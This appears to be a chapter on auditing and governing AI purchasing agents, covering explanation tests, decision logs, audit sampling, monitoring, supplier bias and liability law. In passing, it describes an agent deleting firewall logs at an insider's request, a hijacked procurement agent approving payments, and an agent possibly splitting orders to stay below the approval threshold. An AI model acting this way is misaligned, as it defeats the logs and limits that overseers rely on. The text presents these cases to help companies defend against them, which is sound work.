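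These findings suggest showing the planner different information, but they do not justify hiding the reasons for an order. If the planner has missed the supplier's email about a delay, seeing it can settle the disagreement at once. If the planner has read the email and still disagrees with the software's stock level, describing the formula mostly invites the planner to dispute a figure that is usually better than their own. The screen can therefore lead with facts the planner can check and the software's record in similar cases, and keep the full calculation one click away.

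### Weighing the good and bad effects of an explanation

An explanation can help a planner catch wrong orders but can also lead the planner to spoil correct ones. The review rule from earlier can be used to compare these two effects. In that example, 2% of orders were wrong. The planner caught 60% of the wrong orders and spoiled 5% of the correct ones, at a loss of $200 per spoiled order.

Suppose an explanation raises the share of wrong orders caught from 60% to 70%, but also raises the share of correct orders spoiled from 5% to 8%. For each order reviewed, the extra spoiled orders cost 0.98 × 0.03 × $200 = $5.88. The extra catches save 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 times the loss from a wrong order, so the explanation pays only if a wrong order would lose more than $2,940. If reading it takes an extra minute, at a labour cost of $60 an hour, the threshold rises to $3,440. On these figures, a company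 should show the explanation for large orders and leave it out for small ones, even though it is equally true for both.

### An acceptance test for an explanation method

A company should run these tests on its own decisions before planners rely on a method, and set the pass marks before it sees the results. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. **Faithfulness.** Take 100 past orders. For each, change the three inputs that the explanation ranks highest, then change three others that also vary from order to order. The named inputs should move the order more in at least 90 cases. With an LLM agent, compare averages over repeated runs. If the system includes other companies' models, run the whole system each time.
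2. **Stability.** Retrain the model 20 times on different samples of the data, and explain the same orders each time. If the leading input changes in more than four of the 20, the screen should not present it as the main reason. For an LLM agent, repeat the explanation 20 times instead.
3. **Usefulness.** Randomly assign products to a screen with the explanation or one without it. Add some faulty orders that cannot reach a supplier, and compare how many the planners catch, how many right orders they spoil, how long they take, and the profit.

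The usefulness test needs the most data. To detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of faulty orders that planners catch, the company needs about 84 faulty orders for each screen. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 360 per screen, and detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of correct orders that planners spoil takes more than 1,000 correct orders per screen. A small company may be able to detect only a large benefit, but it can still run the faithfulness and stability tests in full, because they need computing time rather than planners' time.

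A method that fails the faithfulness test should not be shown to planners, even if they like it or accept more orders because of it, since they would be relying on a false reason. A method that is faithful and stable but doesn't improve planners' decisions can still be available to auditors. The company has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, changes an agent's prompt, or receives a vendor update.

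## Keeping records and auditing decisions

Even a faithful explanation is of little use in a dispute a year later if nobody can recover the data, settings and limits behind the order. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable, meaning people can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence. A company has to set up its record-keeping before the agent starts work, because it cannot recover data it never saved.

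### What a decision log has to hold

Companies often have many of the necessary records, but not in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day and who approved them. In many current systems, this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

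A decision log keeps the inputs, versions, permissions, output and approvals for each decision together. The table shows an entry for the shop's order of 79 units. In this example, an LLM reads the supplier's messages and sets the lead time, and the base-stock formula then calculates the quantity.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Weekly reorder of one product, Monday 7 September 2026, 06:00 |
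| Data as seen | 150 units on hand, 100 on order; average weekly demand 100, standard deviation 20; lead time 2 weeks; margin 4, holding cost 1; copies of the stock, sales and supplier files |
| Versions | Dated release of the LLM and its settings; prompt 12; formula 3 |
| Tool calls | Read the three files and the supplier's latest email; ran the formula, which returned a target of 329.15 |
| Limits in force | Agent alone up to 150 units; planner up to 450; nothing above 450 |
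| Alternatives considered | 184 units, for a lead time of 3 weeks; the supplier's email confirmed 2 weeks |
| Output | Order for 79 units, sent at 06:01 from the ordering agent's own login |
| Approver | Nobody for this order; the head of purchasing approved the 150-unit limit on 3 August |
| Outcome, added later | 79 units arrived on 21 September; the invoice matched; 38 units were left on 27 September |

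The log should include copies of the data because databases change. Suppose staff later correct the sales file for returned goods, and average weekly demand falls from 100 to 96. An auditor who uses the corrected file would calculate an order of 67 and might report the original order of 79 as an error, although it was right on the data available that morning. Knowing the outcome helps the company learn, but a shortage does not by itself show that the order was wrong.

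Official guidance is largely consistent on what to record. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from a committee of five American accounting and audit bodies, lists prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions, parameters and plugins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds tool calls, outcomes and the plans an agent rejected. An agent's account of why it rejected a plan is only its own statement, so it needs the same tests as any other explanation.

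None of this is a finished standard. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guidance from COSO's authoritative frameworks. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that neither the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, nor its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was final. According to the German technology association VDE, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what the company using the system should monitor. For now, a company has to decide for itself exactly what to record.

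Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a log of every event can still be hard to use, because reviewers have to work out which events mattered. Their software, demonstrated on data analysis and coding, links each conclusion to the steps and files behind it. In the shop's log, links from the 79 to the lead time and from the lead time to the supplier's email would save an auditor from reading everything the agent opened that morning.

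SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, an opinion piece by Arun Kumar of the technology consultancy Altimetrik, recommends permanent audit trails for high-impact decisions and lighter records for the rest. Storage is rarely a good reason to record less. If each entry takes 50 kilobytes, 4,000 orders a day fill about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Planners' time costs more than storage, so a company can ask them for written reasons only when they change an order or approve an exception.

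### Protecting the log

An agent should not be able to edit its own log. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies, describes a scenario in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A purchasing company can instead have the checkpoint that releases orders write the log to storage that neither the agent nor the planners can change.

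Software can also make tampering visible by adding a fingerprint to each entry, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody changes an entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. Replacing that fingerprint creates a mismatch in the next entry, so every later fingerprint would have to be replaced too. Someone with full control of the storage could do this, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside purchasing. Fingerprints reveal only changes made after an entry is recorded, not whether a stock figure was false when the software recorded it.

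### Why an LLM's decision may not reproduce exactly

An auditor who reruns the formula on the saved data gets 79.15 every time, but the LLM may give a different answer to the same prompt. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks at random among the likely ones. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, which should remove the variation but often does not.

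One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how this affects LLMs, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its sums, so other customers' traffic can slightly shift the model's probabilities. If "two" and "three" weeks are almost equally likely, that shift can change the lead time and everything that follows from it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using four graphics processors instead of two also generally increased the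 variation, while higher-precision arithmetic largely prevented it.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproduction of a model's output a tractable engineering problem, because engineers have already built servers whose output does not depend on how requests are batched. These servers are slower, but a company with its own model might accept that for important orders. A customer of a closed model usually cannot control batching, and the vendor may have retired the model version by the time of the audit.

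The log records the LLM's actual output, a lead time of two weeks, so the auditor can still recompute every later step exactly. The saved email shows whether the evidence supported that lead time, and the agent's limits show whether it was authorized to send the order.

If the same version is still available, an auditor can also rerun it many times to check whether a decision was typical. Suppose an agent that sets quantities itself ordered 140 units, but 100 reruns on the saved inputs all give between 75 and 85. At 95% confidence, the chance of an order outside that range is below 3% per run. The auditor should then suspect that the log omits an input or records the wrong version, though the original order could also have been a rare result.

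### Choosing which orders to audit

An audit starts with a complete list of the decisions under review, known as the population. If the list comes only from the agent's log, the audit will miss any order missing from the log, so the auditor should compare the log with invoices and bank payments. If the log lists 4,000 orders for a quarter but the invoices and payments show 4,012, the company has to explain the other 12 before sampling starts. The auditor also needs the decisions that led to no order, such as blocked orders and weeks when the agent bought nothing, because wrongly failing to reorder can leave a shelf empty without creating a purchase order to examine.

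Software can recompute the arithmetic of all 4,000 orders in minutes. Auditors need a sample for checks that take a person's time, such as confirming a lead time with the supplier. If 1% of orders are wrong, a random sample of 299 has just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of including no wrong ones. Auditors who find no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

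One error in the sample of 299 orders raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. An auditor who wants to allow for one error and still support a rate below 1% needs 473 orders, and has to choose that number at the start because extending the sample only after finding an error gives the agent a second chance to pass. If the auditor would notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 299 orders supports a rate below 1.25%.

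These figures count errors and ignore how much money each one involves. Suppose 10 of the 4,000 orders are worth $300,000 each and the others average $500. The ten make up 60% of the total value, but a random sample of 299 has a 46% chance of missing them all. Even if all ten were wrong, the error rate would be just 0.25%. The auditor should therefore check all ten and draw the 299 from the remaining 3,990.

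Orders placed after a change to the model or prompt need their own sample too. If the company changed the prompt before the last 300 orders of the quarter, a sample of 299 from the whole quarter would include only about 22 of those 300. Even if all 22 are right, the new prompt's error rate could be as high as 13%.

### Checking the sampled orders

For each sampled order, the auditor recomputes the quantity and then checks the inputs against records that the agent did not produce, such as the supplier's confirmation of the lead time. An auditor who only recomputed the quantity would approve the shop's order for 1,927 units, because the formula does give 1,927 for the mistyped lead time.

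Next, the auditor traces the order to its contract and delivery. The supplier should have been on the approved list that day, the order should carry the contract price, and the warehouse should have a receipt for 79 units. The auditor should also trace some payments back to the log, because checking only orders in the log cannot reveal a payment for something nobody ordered.

The log shows which limits were supposed to apply, but the auditor has to test whether they work. The auditor can use the agent's login on a copy of the system to try to order 451 units, add a supplier and raise the agent's own limit. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about software that checks permissions only when it starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The auditor should therefore withdraw a permission while the agent is running and see whether its next attempt fails.

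Finally, the auditor looks for patterns across products and suppliers that don't show up in a single order. If 2% of past orders were for 140 to 150 units, the auditor would expect about 80 such orders among 4,000 new orders. Finding 240 could mean that the agent is splitting large orders to stay below the size that requires a planner, or that the company now sells more of a product that comes in cases of 144. Several orders for one product on the same day, or a supplier whose prices rise faster than other suppliers', are also worth investigating.

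### Applying purchasing controls to agents

Companies had ways of preventing purchasing fraud long before they had AI agents. Separation of duties assigns choosing suppliers, placing orders, receiving goods and approving payments to different people, so a dishonest buyer cannot invent a supplier and pay it. Three-way matching holds a payment until the order, the receipt and the invoice agree.

An agent that selects suppliers, places orders and approves invoices can defeat both controls. Suppose the contract price is $10 a unit, but the supplier emails a price list showing $14 and the agent accepts it. The agent orders 79 units at $14, 79 units arrive, and the supplier invoices them at $14. The order, receipt and invoice agree, so the agent approves the payment and the company overpays by $316. If the agent can also record receipts, the company may pay for goods that never arrived.

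The Australian Signals Directorate describes a more serious hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might include reordering shopping bags but is unlikely to include approving payments.

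A company can restore the separation by dividing the work:

- A person approves new suppliers and any change to prices or bank details.
- The ordering agent chooses only among approved suppliers and cannot pay them.
- Warehouse staff record what arrives.
- Ordinary software compares the invoice with the contract as well as with the order and receipt.

The $14 invoice would fail the comparison with the contract. Comparing a few numbers does not require an LLM, and COSO notes that simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. Using several agents instead of one would help less, because agents running on the same model and reading the same email may all accept the false price.

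COSO also recommends that different people configure an AI system and approve its output. Otherwise a planner could raise the agent's limit from 150 to 450 units to have fewer orders to review. In COSO's example of an agent that posts accounting entries, several people have to approve a new threshold, and staff then check a sample of the results.

Every agent needs its own login. If three agents share one, the log cannot show which of them placed an order, and anyone who steals the login can act as any of them. The approver's name has to come from the approver's login, because an agent that can fill in the approval field could enter anyone's name.

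Standards for agent identities are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at the US standards institute NIST to link an agent's actions to its identity and to the person who delegated the authority. The draft asks the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs but does not yet offer a method. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST's next steps are due to be presented in November.

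### Monitoring between audits

A quarterly audit may find a fault three months late, so the company also needs measures it can check daily or weekly. Singapore's framework recommends both continuous monitoring and regular audits, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*.

An agent's accuracy can drift, or decline gradually, as markets, data or the model change. To rule out the market as the cause, the company can run the same 50 saved cases through the agent every night. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 20 units, as in the earlier example, a shift of 12 units between two nights' averages would be very unlikely to be chance. The company then needs to check whether the vendor has updated the model or somebody has edited the prompt.

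Kumar recommends running an older model on the same live data and raising an alert when the two models' outputs differ widely. An alert can show that something has changed, but not which model is right. If both models use the same wrong lead time, their outputs may match exactly.

**Override rates.** Suppose planners normally change 10% of the 200 orders they review each week. The standard deviation of that rate is about 2 percentage points, so a week at 17% calls for an investigation. A fall to 3% does too, because the agent may have improved or the planners may have stopped looking closely. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and planting faulty orders among those under review is a direct way to do one.

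If the variance of orders doubles while sales vary as usual, the agent may be overreacting. If its orders for the 50 saved cases are unchanged, the cause is more likely to be new data, such as longer lead times or a shift in stock levels.

**Near misses** are mistakes that a limit or a planner stopped in time. A blocked order for 1,927 units costs almost nothing, but the 20-week lead time that caused it may also have inflated smaller orders to the same supplier that stayed under the limit. A month without blocked orders may mean that the agent is working well or that the limit is disconnected. The earlier test with an oversized order can show which.

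Alerts also have to cover things that fail to happen. COSO gives the example of software that recorded expected expenses based on past invoices but missed them when a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing. Staff noticed the gap only in their month-end comparison, and the company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns. Companies need a similar alert for when an AI purchasing agent stops ordering a product that still sells.

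### Checking for unjustified differences between suppliers

IMDA names biased vendor selection in procurement as an unfair action an agent may take. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven LLMs on choices between software tools that did the same job. The models either fixated on one provider or favoured tools that appeared earlier in the list, and small changes to a tool's description could change which one they chose. This result is a good reason to test a purchasing agent, although newer models may behave differently and software tools are not suppliers of goods.

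To check for bias, an auditor needs pairs of cases that differ in one detail. Suppliers' shares of the orders are not enough, since new suppliers may win fewer tenders because they charge more or deliver late. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) uses such pairs in a simulated hospital, where the patients in each pair have the same clinical condition but differ in one attribute, such as nationality or religion. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) also uses matched comparisons and controls for position in the list.

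To check whether wording affects which supplier the system chooses, the auditor could run each of 200 past tenders twice, with one offer written first in polished English and then in clumsy English. The offer's price, delivery time, quality and place in the list stay the same. Suppose the offer wins with only one of the two wordings in 40 tenders. If wording did not matter, each version would win about 20 of them by chance. If the polished version wins 30, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.2%.

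The company should decide in advance which differences in how it treats suppliers it can justify. A supplier's history of late deliveries is a fair reason to prefer a competitor, but the fluency of its emails is not, unless the job requires fluent writing.

Negotiating agents need a separate check because the terms they reach may depend on which model they use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated procurement talks and measured how the two sides divided the surplus, which is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a supplier would accept. Buyers' shares ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% across Alibaba's Qwen models, and from 44.3% to 53.9% across Google's Gemini models. If a shop would pay up to $12 and the supplier would accept as little as $8, a buyer's share of 52.7% means a price of $9.89, and 91.4% means $8.34. Hard bargaining isn't unfair in itself, but a company that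 switches models halfway through a round of negotiations could pay two similar suppliers very different prices without being able to justify the difference.

### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors work for the company, while external auditors come from a separate firm. They differ mainly in independence and access.

| | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Limited by employment; stronger if auditors report to the board and not to the head of supply chain | Usually greater, though the company pays the fee |
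| Access | Systems, staff and logs throughout the year | Whatever the law or contract provides, often for a few weeks |
| Typical scope | Any risk the board considers important, including the treatment of suppliers | In an audit of the accounts, errors large enough to mislead readers |

Internal auditors are better placed than external auditors to test permissions and follow an agent through several updates, but they should not audit controls they designed. A supplier that alleges bias is more likely to trust an external auditor. The company may have to commission that work separately from its financial audit, because unfair treatment of one small supplier is unlikely to affect the accounts.

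External financial auditors will also want to know whether the company uses AI output as evidence that its financial controls work. COSO says a company does this if a manager approves an entry based only on the AI's match. The company then has to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sample, and record how it resolved exceptions. It can keep fewer records if a person redoes the matching for some or all of the entries and documents the review.

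Neither internal nor external auditors can normally inspect a vendor's closed model. The contract should therefore require notice of model updates, access to the logs the vendor holds, and permission to run tests. It should give external auditors the same rights, or they may have to rely on results that the vendor or the company selected.

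## Settling who answers for a wrong decision

An audit can establish what went wrong, but somebody still has to pay for the mistake. Suppose the shop belongs to a retailer that gets its sales data from an outside service and its ordering agent from a software vendor, which uses another company's LLM. One night a fault makes the data service resend the last ten weeks of sales. The retailer's import program adds the new file to the old one, so every sale appears twice.

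The agent now sees average weekly demand of 200 units with a standard deviation of 40, instead of 100 and 20. The base-stock level doubles:

600 + 0.8416 × 40 × √3 = 658

With 250 units on hand or on order, the agent proposes ordering 408 units instead of 79. This is more than the 150 it may order without approval but less than the hard limit of 450, so the order goes to a planner, who approves it. The supplier accepts, and the shop will receive 329 units too many. Even if someone removes the duplicate before the next order, holding the extra stock until customers buy it costs about $716. The file covers 200 similar products, so the total loss is about $143,000.

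### What each party controlled and could have known

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The import program, the agent's limits and the planners' workload | That recorded sales were twice the money in the tills |
| Software vendor | The checks that run before the agent proposes an order | That files sometimes arrive twice |
| Model developer | The LLM's general behaviour | Nothing about this file |
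| Data service | The file, and whether it labelled the second copy as a replacement | That it had sent the same weeks twice |
| Planner | A yes or no on each order | That 200 products had all jumped on the same morning |

The retailer appears to have had the best chance of preventing the loss, since only it could compare the sales file with its takings. The data service was the only party that knew about the fault that night. The model developer was least directly involved in the mistake, although one might reasonably expect an LLM that reads a sales file to flag figures that double overnight.

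### Cause, management and law

"Who is responsible?" can mean three things. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission affected the outcome. Managerial responsibility belongs to whoever had the job of preventing the mistake and the means to do it. Legal responsibility belongs to whoever must perform the contract or compensate someone else. In this case, the data service started the chain of events, the head of purchasing had left one planner to review 200 orders, and the retailer owes the supplier the price of the goods.

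Opacity hinders all three. If nobody can tell whether the agent relied on the sales file or on a supplier's email about a promotion, the data service can deny that its file caused the order. The retailer can test this by removing the duplicate and rerunning the agent, if the same model version is still available. The test is harder when several vendors' models use each other's outputs, because errors build up when a company combines the models' explanations.

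A planner who had no way to see that the demand figure was wrong may have a valid defence. But the head of purchasing chose software that planners could not check, and is still responsible for that choice, however hard the software is to understand.

A party claiming compensation usually has to prove its case, but the other side may hold the logs and the code. The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), acknowledges in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that poor explainability and traceability can make existing rules on mistake and liability harder to apply. The model law leaves the burden of proof to national law.

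### Whether an explanation would settle the blame

Suppose the retailer learns from a perfect explanation that the agent ordered 408 units because the file contained every sale twice, and that it would have ordered 79 without the duplicates. This rules out any influence from the supplier's email. If other good models also propose about 408 units from the same file, there is little reason to blame this particular LLM.

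Four failures remain: the data service sent an unlabelled copy, the import program added it, the vendor's software did not check for duplicates, and the planner approved the order. The order would have been right if any one of them had not happened. The Shapley value, used earlier to divide a rise in the order among its inputs, assigns each failure a quarter of the blame. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not account for who had promised to do what.

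Who is liable can depend on the contract, even when the explanation is the same. If the vendor's contract says that its software rejects duplicate files, the vendor has broken its contract. If the contract instead makes the retailer responsible for checking its own data, the vendor probably owes nothing, although the agent read the same file and placed the same order for the same reason. The law firm Foley & Lardner writes in an article on agent liability that technology may explain a decision but "will not excuse the consequences". An explanation can therefore settle much of the argument about causes, but the parties also need to know each other's duties.

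### When the approver has no real power

The decision log lists the planner as the approver, so the planner is easy to blame. But the planner had one working day for 200 reviews, too many for one person even at three minutes each. The screen also showed average demand of 200 units, taken from the same duplicated file that had misled the agent. Green's warning that human review can shift the blame to a junior employee applies here.

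There is also a case for holding the planner responsible. The planner saw dozens of products jump to about four times their usual order on the same morning and could have asked why. If approvers never answer for what they approve, they have less reason to check it.

A fair way to decide is to ask whether the planner had enough time, a source of information other than the duplicated file, and permission to hold all 200 orders without being blamed for empty shelves. The company may also have evidence from the faulty orders it plants in the queue to test reviewers. If most planners approve orders like these under the same conditions, the design of the review is at fault, and whoever set the workload should answer for it. If most planners catch them, the company can reasonably ask this planner what happened.

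### Whether the order binds the company

Under US law, the retailer could not cancel the order just because software placed it. According to the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. Ohio's version of UETA, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, lets two companies' software form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* gives automated supply-chain procurement as an example of the technology the statute's definition covers.

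The statute calls such software an "electronic agent", but this does not make it an agent in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another person. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) illustrates the difference with a dog that fetches beer from a shop. The owner has to pay even for trips the owner did not authorise, because the dog is the owner's means of buying beer.

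The retailer's internal limits may not protect it either. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about customer-service chatbots, distinguishes actual authority (what a company allows its software to do) from apparent authority (what the company leads others to believe the software may do). A supplier that has filled the agent's orders for a year has good reason to rely on the next one. If the agent had sent an order for 500 units because the hard limit was disconnected, the supplier could probably hold the retailer to the order, unless the retailer had told the supplier about the limit.

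Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises UETA's rules about errors in connection with agents that exceed their instructions. These rules mainly protect individuals who make a mistake when dealing with a machine, and companies whose trading partner skipped an agreed checking procedure. The retailer's own software made this mistake, so the rules are a weak defence unless the supplier had agreed to query unusual orders and failed to.

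**The UN model law** reaches a similar result and adds a possible way out. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system, even if the result was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

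1. The company that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The retailer can argue that the second condition is met, because the supplier received 200 orders at about four times their usual size in one morning. Its case on the first is weak, because its own planner looked at the order for 408 units and approved it. The approval did not prevent the error, and it probably weakened the retailer's best legal argument for escaping the contract.

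**A recent US ruling** points in the same direction on a different question. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser assistant that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and places orders for them. Amazon sued and obtained an injunction, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reason that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

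The court was interpreting a law against computer intrusion. It did not decide who is bound by an agent's order, and it expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts. The technical set-up also mattered. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assistant worked through the customer's own device and had no direct connection from Perplexity's servers to Amazon's. A court might treat a purchasing agent differently if it runs on its vendor's servers and logs in to suppliers' websites from there. The retailer should also read those websites' terms, since the court left Amazon free to regulate its users' access by contract.

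### Whether a company can blame the software

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that under a California law, AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". If the retailer sued the vendor in California, the vendor could not use this defence, nor could the retailer if somebody else sued it. Both could still argue about what caused the loss, whether it was foreseeable and how much of it was the other side's fault. The vendor would blame the import program.

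Courts elsewhere have mostly rejected similar excuses. In Canada, the journalist Nover reports, Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's incorrect promise of a refund for bereaved passengers. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the two managing directors of a cosmetic medicine company responsible after its chatbot wrongly described them as specialists. According to DLA Piper, the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party but allowed an appeal. The German case concerned misleading advertising, so it is only indirect evidence about responsibility for purchase orders.

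In China, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a promise made by an AI chatbot, as Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. The chatbot had given him the wrong location for a university campus and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if its answer was incorrect. The court reasoned that AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, and that the developer had met its obligations, including warning users about errors.

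The American and Chinese courts both start from the premise that software is not a person, but they draw opposite conclusions. If software is a tool, its user has acted through it, but if it has no intent of its own, perhaps nobody has promised anything. The difference may owe more to the facts than to the theory. The Chinese developer offered a chatbot for information and never gave it the job of making payments, whereas the retailer gave its agent a login to place orders. A company that relies on the Hangzhou ruling to get out of a purchase would be taking a risk.

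### Agreeing the rules with suppliers

The retailer and its supplier can settle much of this between themselves before anything goes wrong. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May. Under the basic clause, each company bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. The parties can then exclude "unexpected outcomes", which the draft defines in three ways.

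| An outcome is unexpected if it | The order for 408 units |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | Not covered if the contract allows up to 450 units |
| Was not one the parties could reasonably expect | Arguable, since duplicated files are a known problem |
| Departs from the settings or objectives that the user chose | Probably not covered, because the agent followed its settings |

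None of them clearly protects the retailer. A narrower limit in the contract would work better. For example, a clause could say that an order above twice the product's average over the past year isn't binding until a named person confirms it from a separate source. In return, the supplier would know which orders it can safely start producing.

One version of the draft also requires prompt notice, and a company that delays remains bound. This is fair to the supplier, which may already be buying materials or turning away other customers. It also gives the retailer's daily monitoring legal value, because the retailer can't give notice of a mistake it hasn't found.

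### What the vendor's contract leaves to the buyer

Paying the supplier does not stop the retailer from claiming against its vendor. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that the model law does not affect such claims, but the contract with the vendor may limit them. According to Foley & Lardner, standard AI contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and may exclude consequential losses (the knock-on costs of a failure). The firm advises manufacturers on such contracts but cites no survey of them, so a company has to check the terms of its own contract.

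Suppose the retailer pays the vendor $60,000 a year. Even if the vendor were entirely at fault, a liability cap at that amount would leave the retailer with about $83,000 of its $143,000 loss. If the contract also excludes consequential losses, the retailer may recover nothing, because Foley & Lardner expects such an exclusion to cover excess inventory.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody's losses. The usual kind covers claims by third parties, so it might pay if the supplier sued over a cancelled order, but not for unsold stock in the retailer's own shops. The retailer would need a separate clause for that.

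The vendor has a reasonable case for some limit on its liability. It charges the same fee whether the retailer lets the agent spend $1,000 or $1 million a day, and the retailer chooses that amount. A sensible compromise sets a higher cap on the vendor's liability for failures it controls, such as leaving out a promised check for duplicates, while the retailer bears losses from its own data and from the authority it chose to give the agent. The parties can write the agent's spending limits into the contract so both know how much is at risk.

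These clauses are of little use without audit rights. The retailer must be able to show that the duplicate check was missing that night, and the evidence may be in logs on the vendor's servers. The contract should give the retailer access to those logs and require the vendor to help with an investigation, including by sharing information it can obtain from the model developer. The retailer usually has no contract with the developer, so it can get that information only through the vendor.

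### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes human oversight duties only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification, such as a lift or a vehicle, or if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment decisions and credit scoring.

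Annex III does not list ordinary inventory and purchasing software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and say that the entries referring to "natural persons" do not cover software that assesses only companies. The retailer's replenishment agent is therefore not high-risk, even if it loses a lot of money. Three situations need more care.

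Annex III covers worker-management systems that allocate tasks according to people's individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. This could include warehouse software that gives the heaviest jobs to the fastest pickers, or an ordering system that also scores planners on their overrides for an annual appraisal. The Commission's draft treats linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the rules.

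**Critical infrastructure.** Annex III also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to narrow the definition of a safety component, excluding systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. An agent that buys spare cable for an electricity company at the lowest cost probably falls outside the definition. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the consequences of a malfunction can also make a system a safety component, so a waterworks that lets an agent manage its stock of disinfectant should take legal advice.

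A high-risk system does not stop being high-risk just because a person approves its decisions, according to the Commission's draft. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

Three articles of the Act matter most here for high-risk systems. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer.

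| Article | Who it concerns | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Mainly the provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | The deployer | Overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need; suitable input data where the deployer controls it; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months; notice to workers |
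| 86 | A person whom a decision significantly affects | A right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 uses "human oversight" broadly and does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Article 86 applies to Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure, and only if the person affected by a decision considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If warehouse software moved a picker to night shifts, the picker might be able to use Article 86, but a supplier that lost an order could not.

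Article 26 is a useful standard even where it does not apply. The planner who approved 408 units may have had the competence and training but did not have the support the article requires, because nobody could check 200 orders in the time available.

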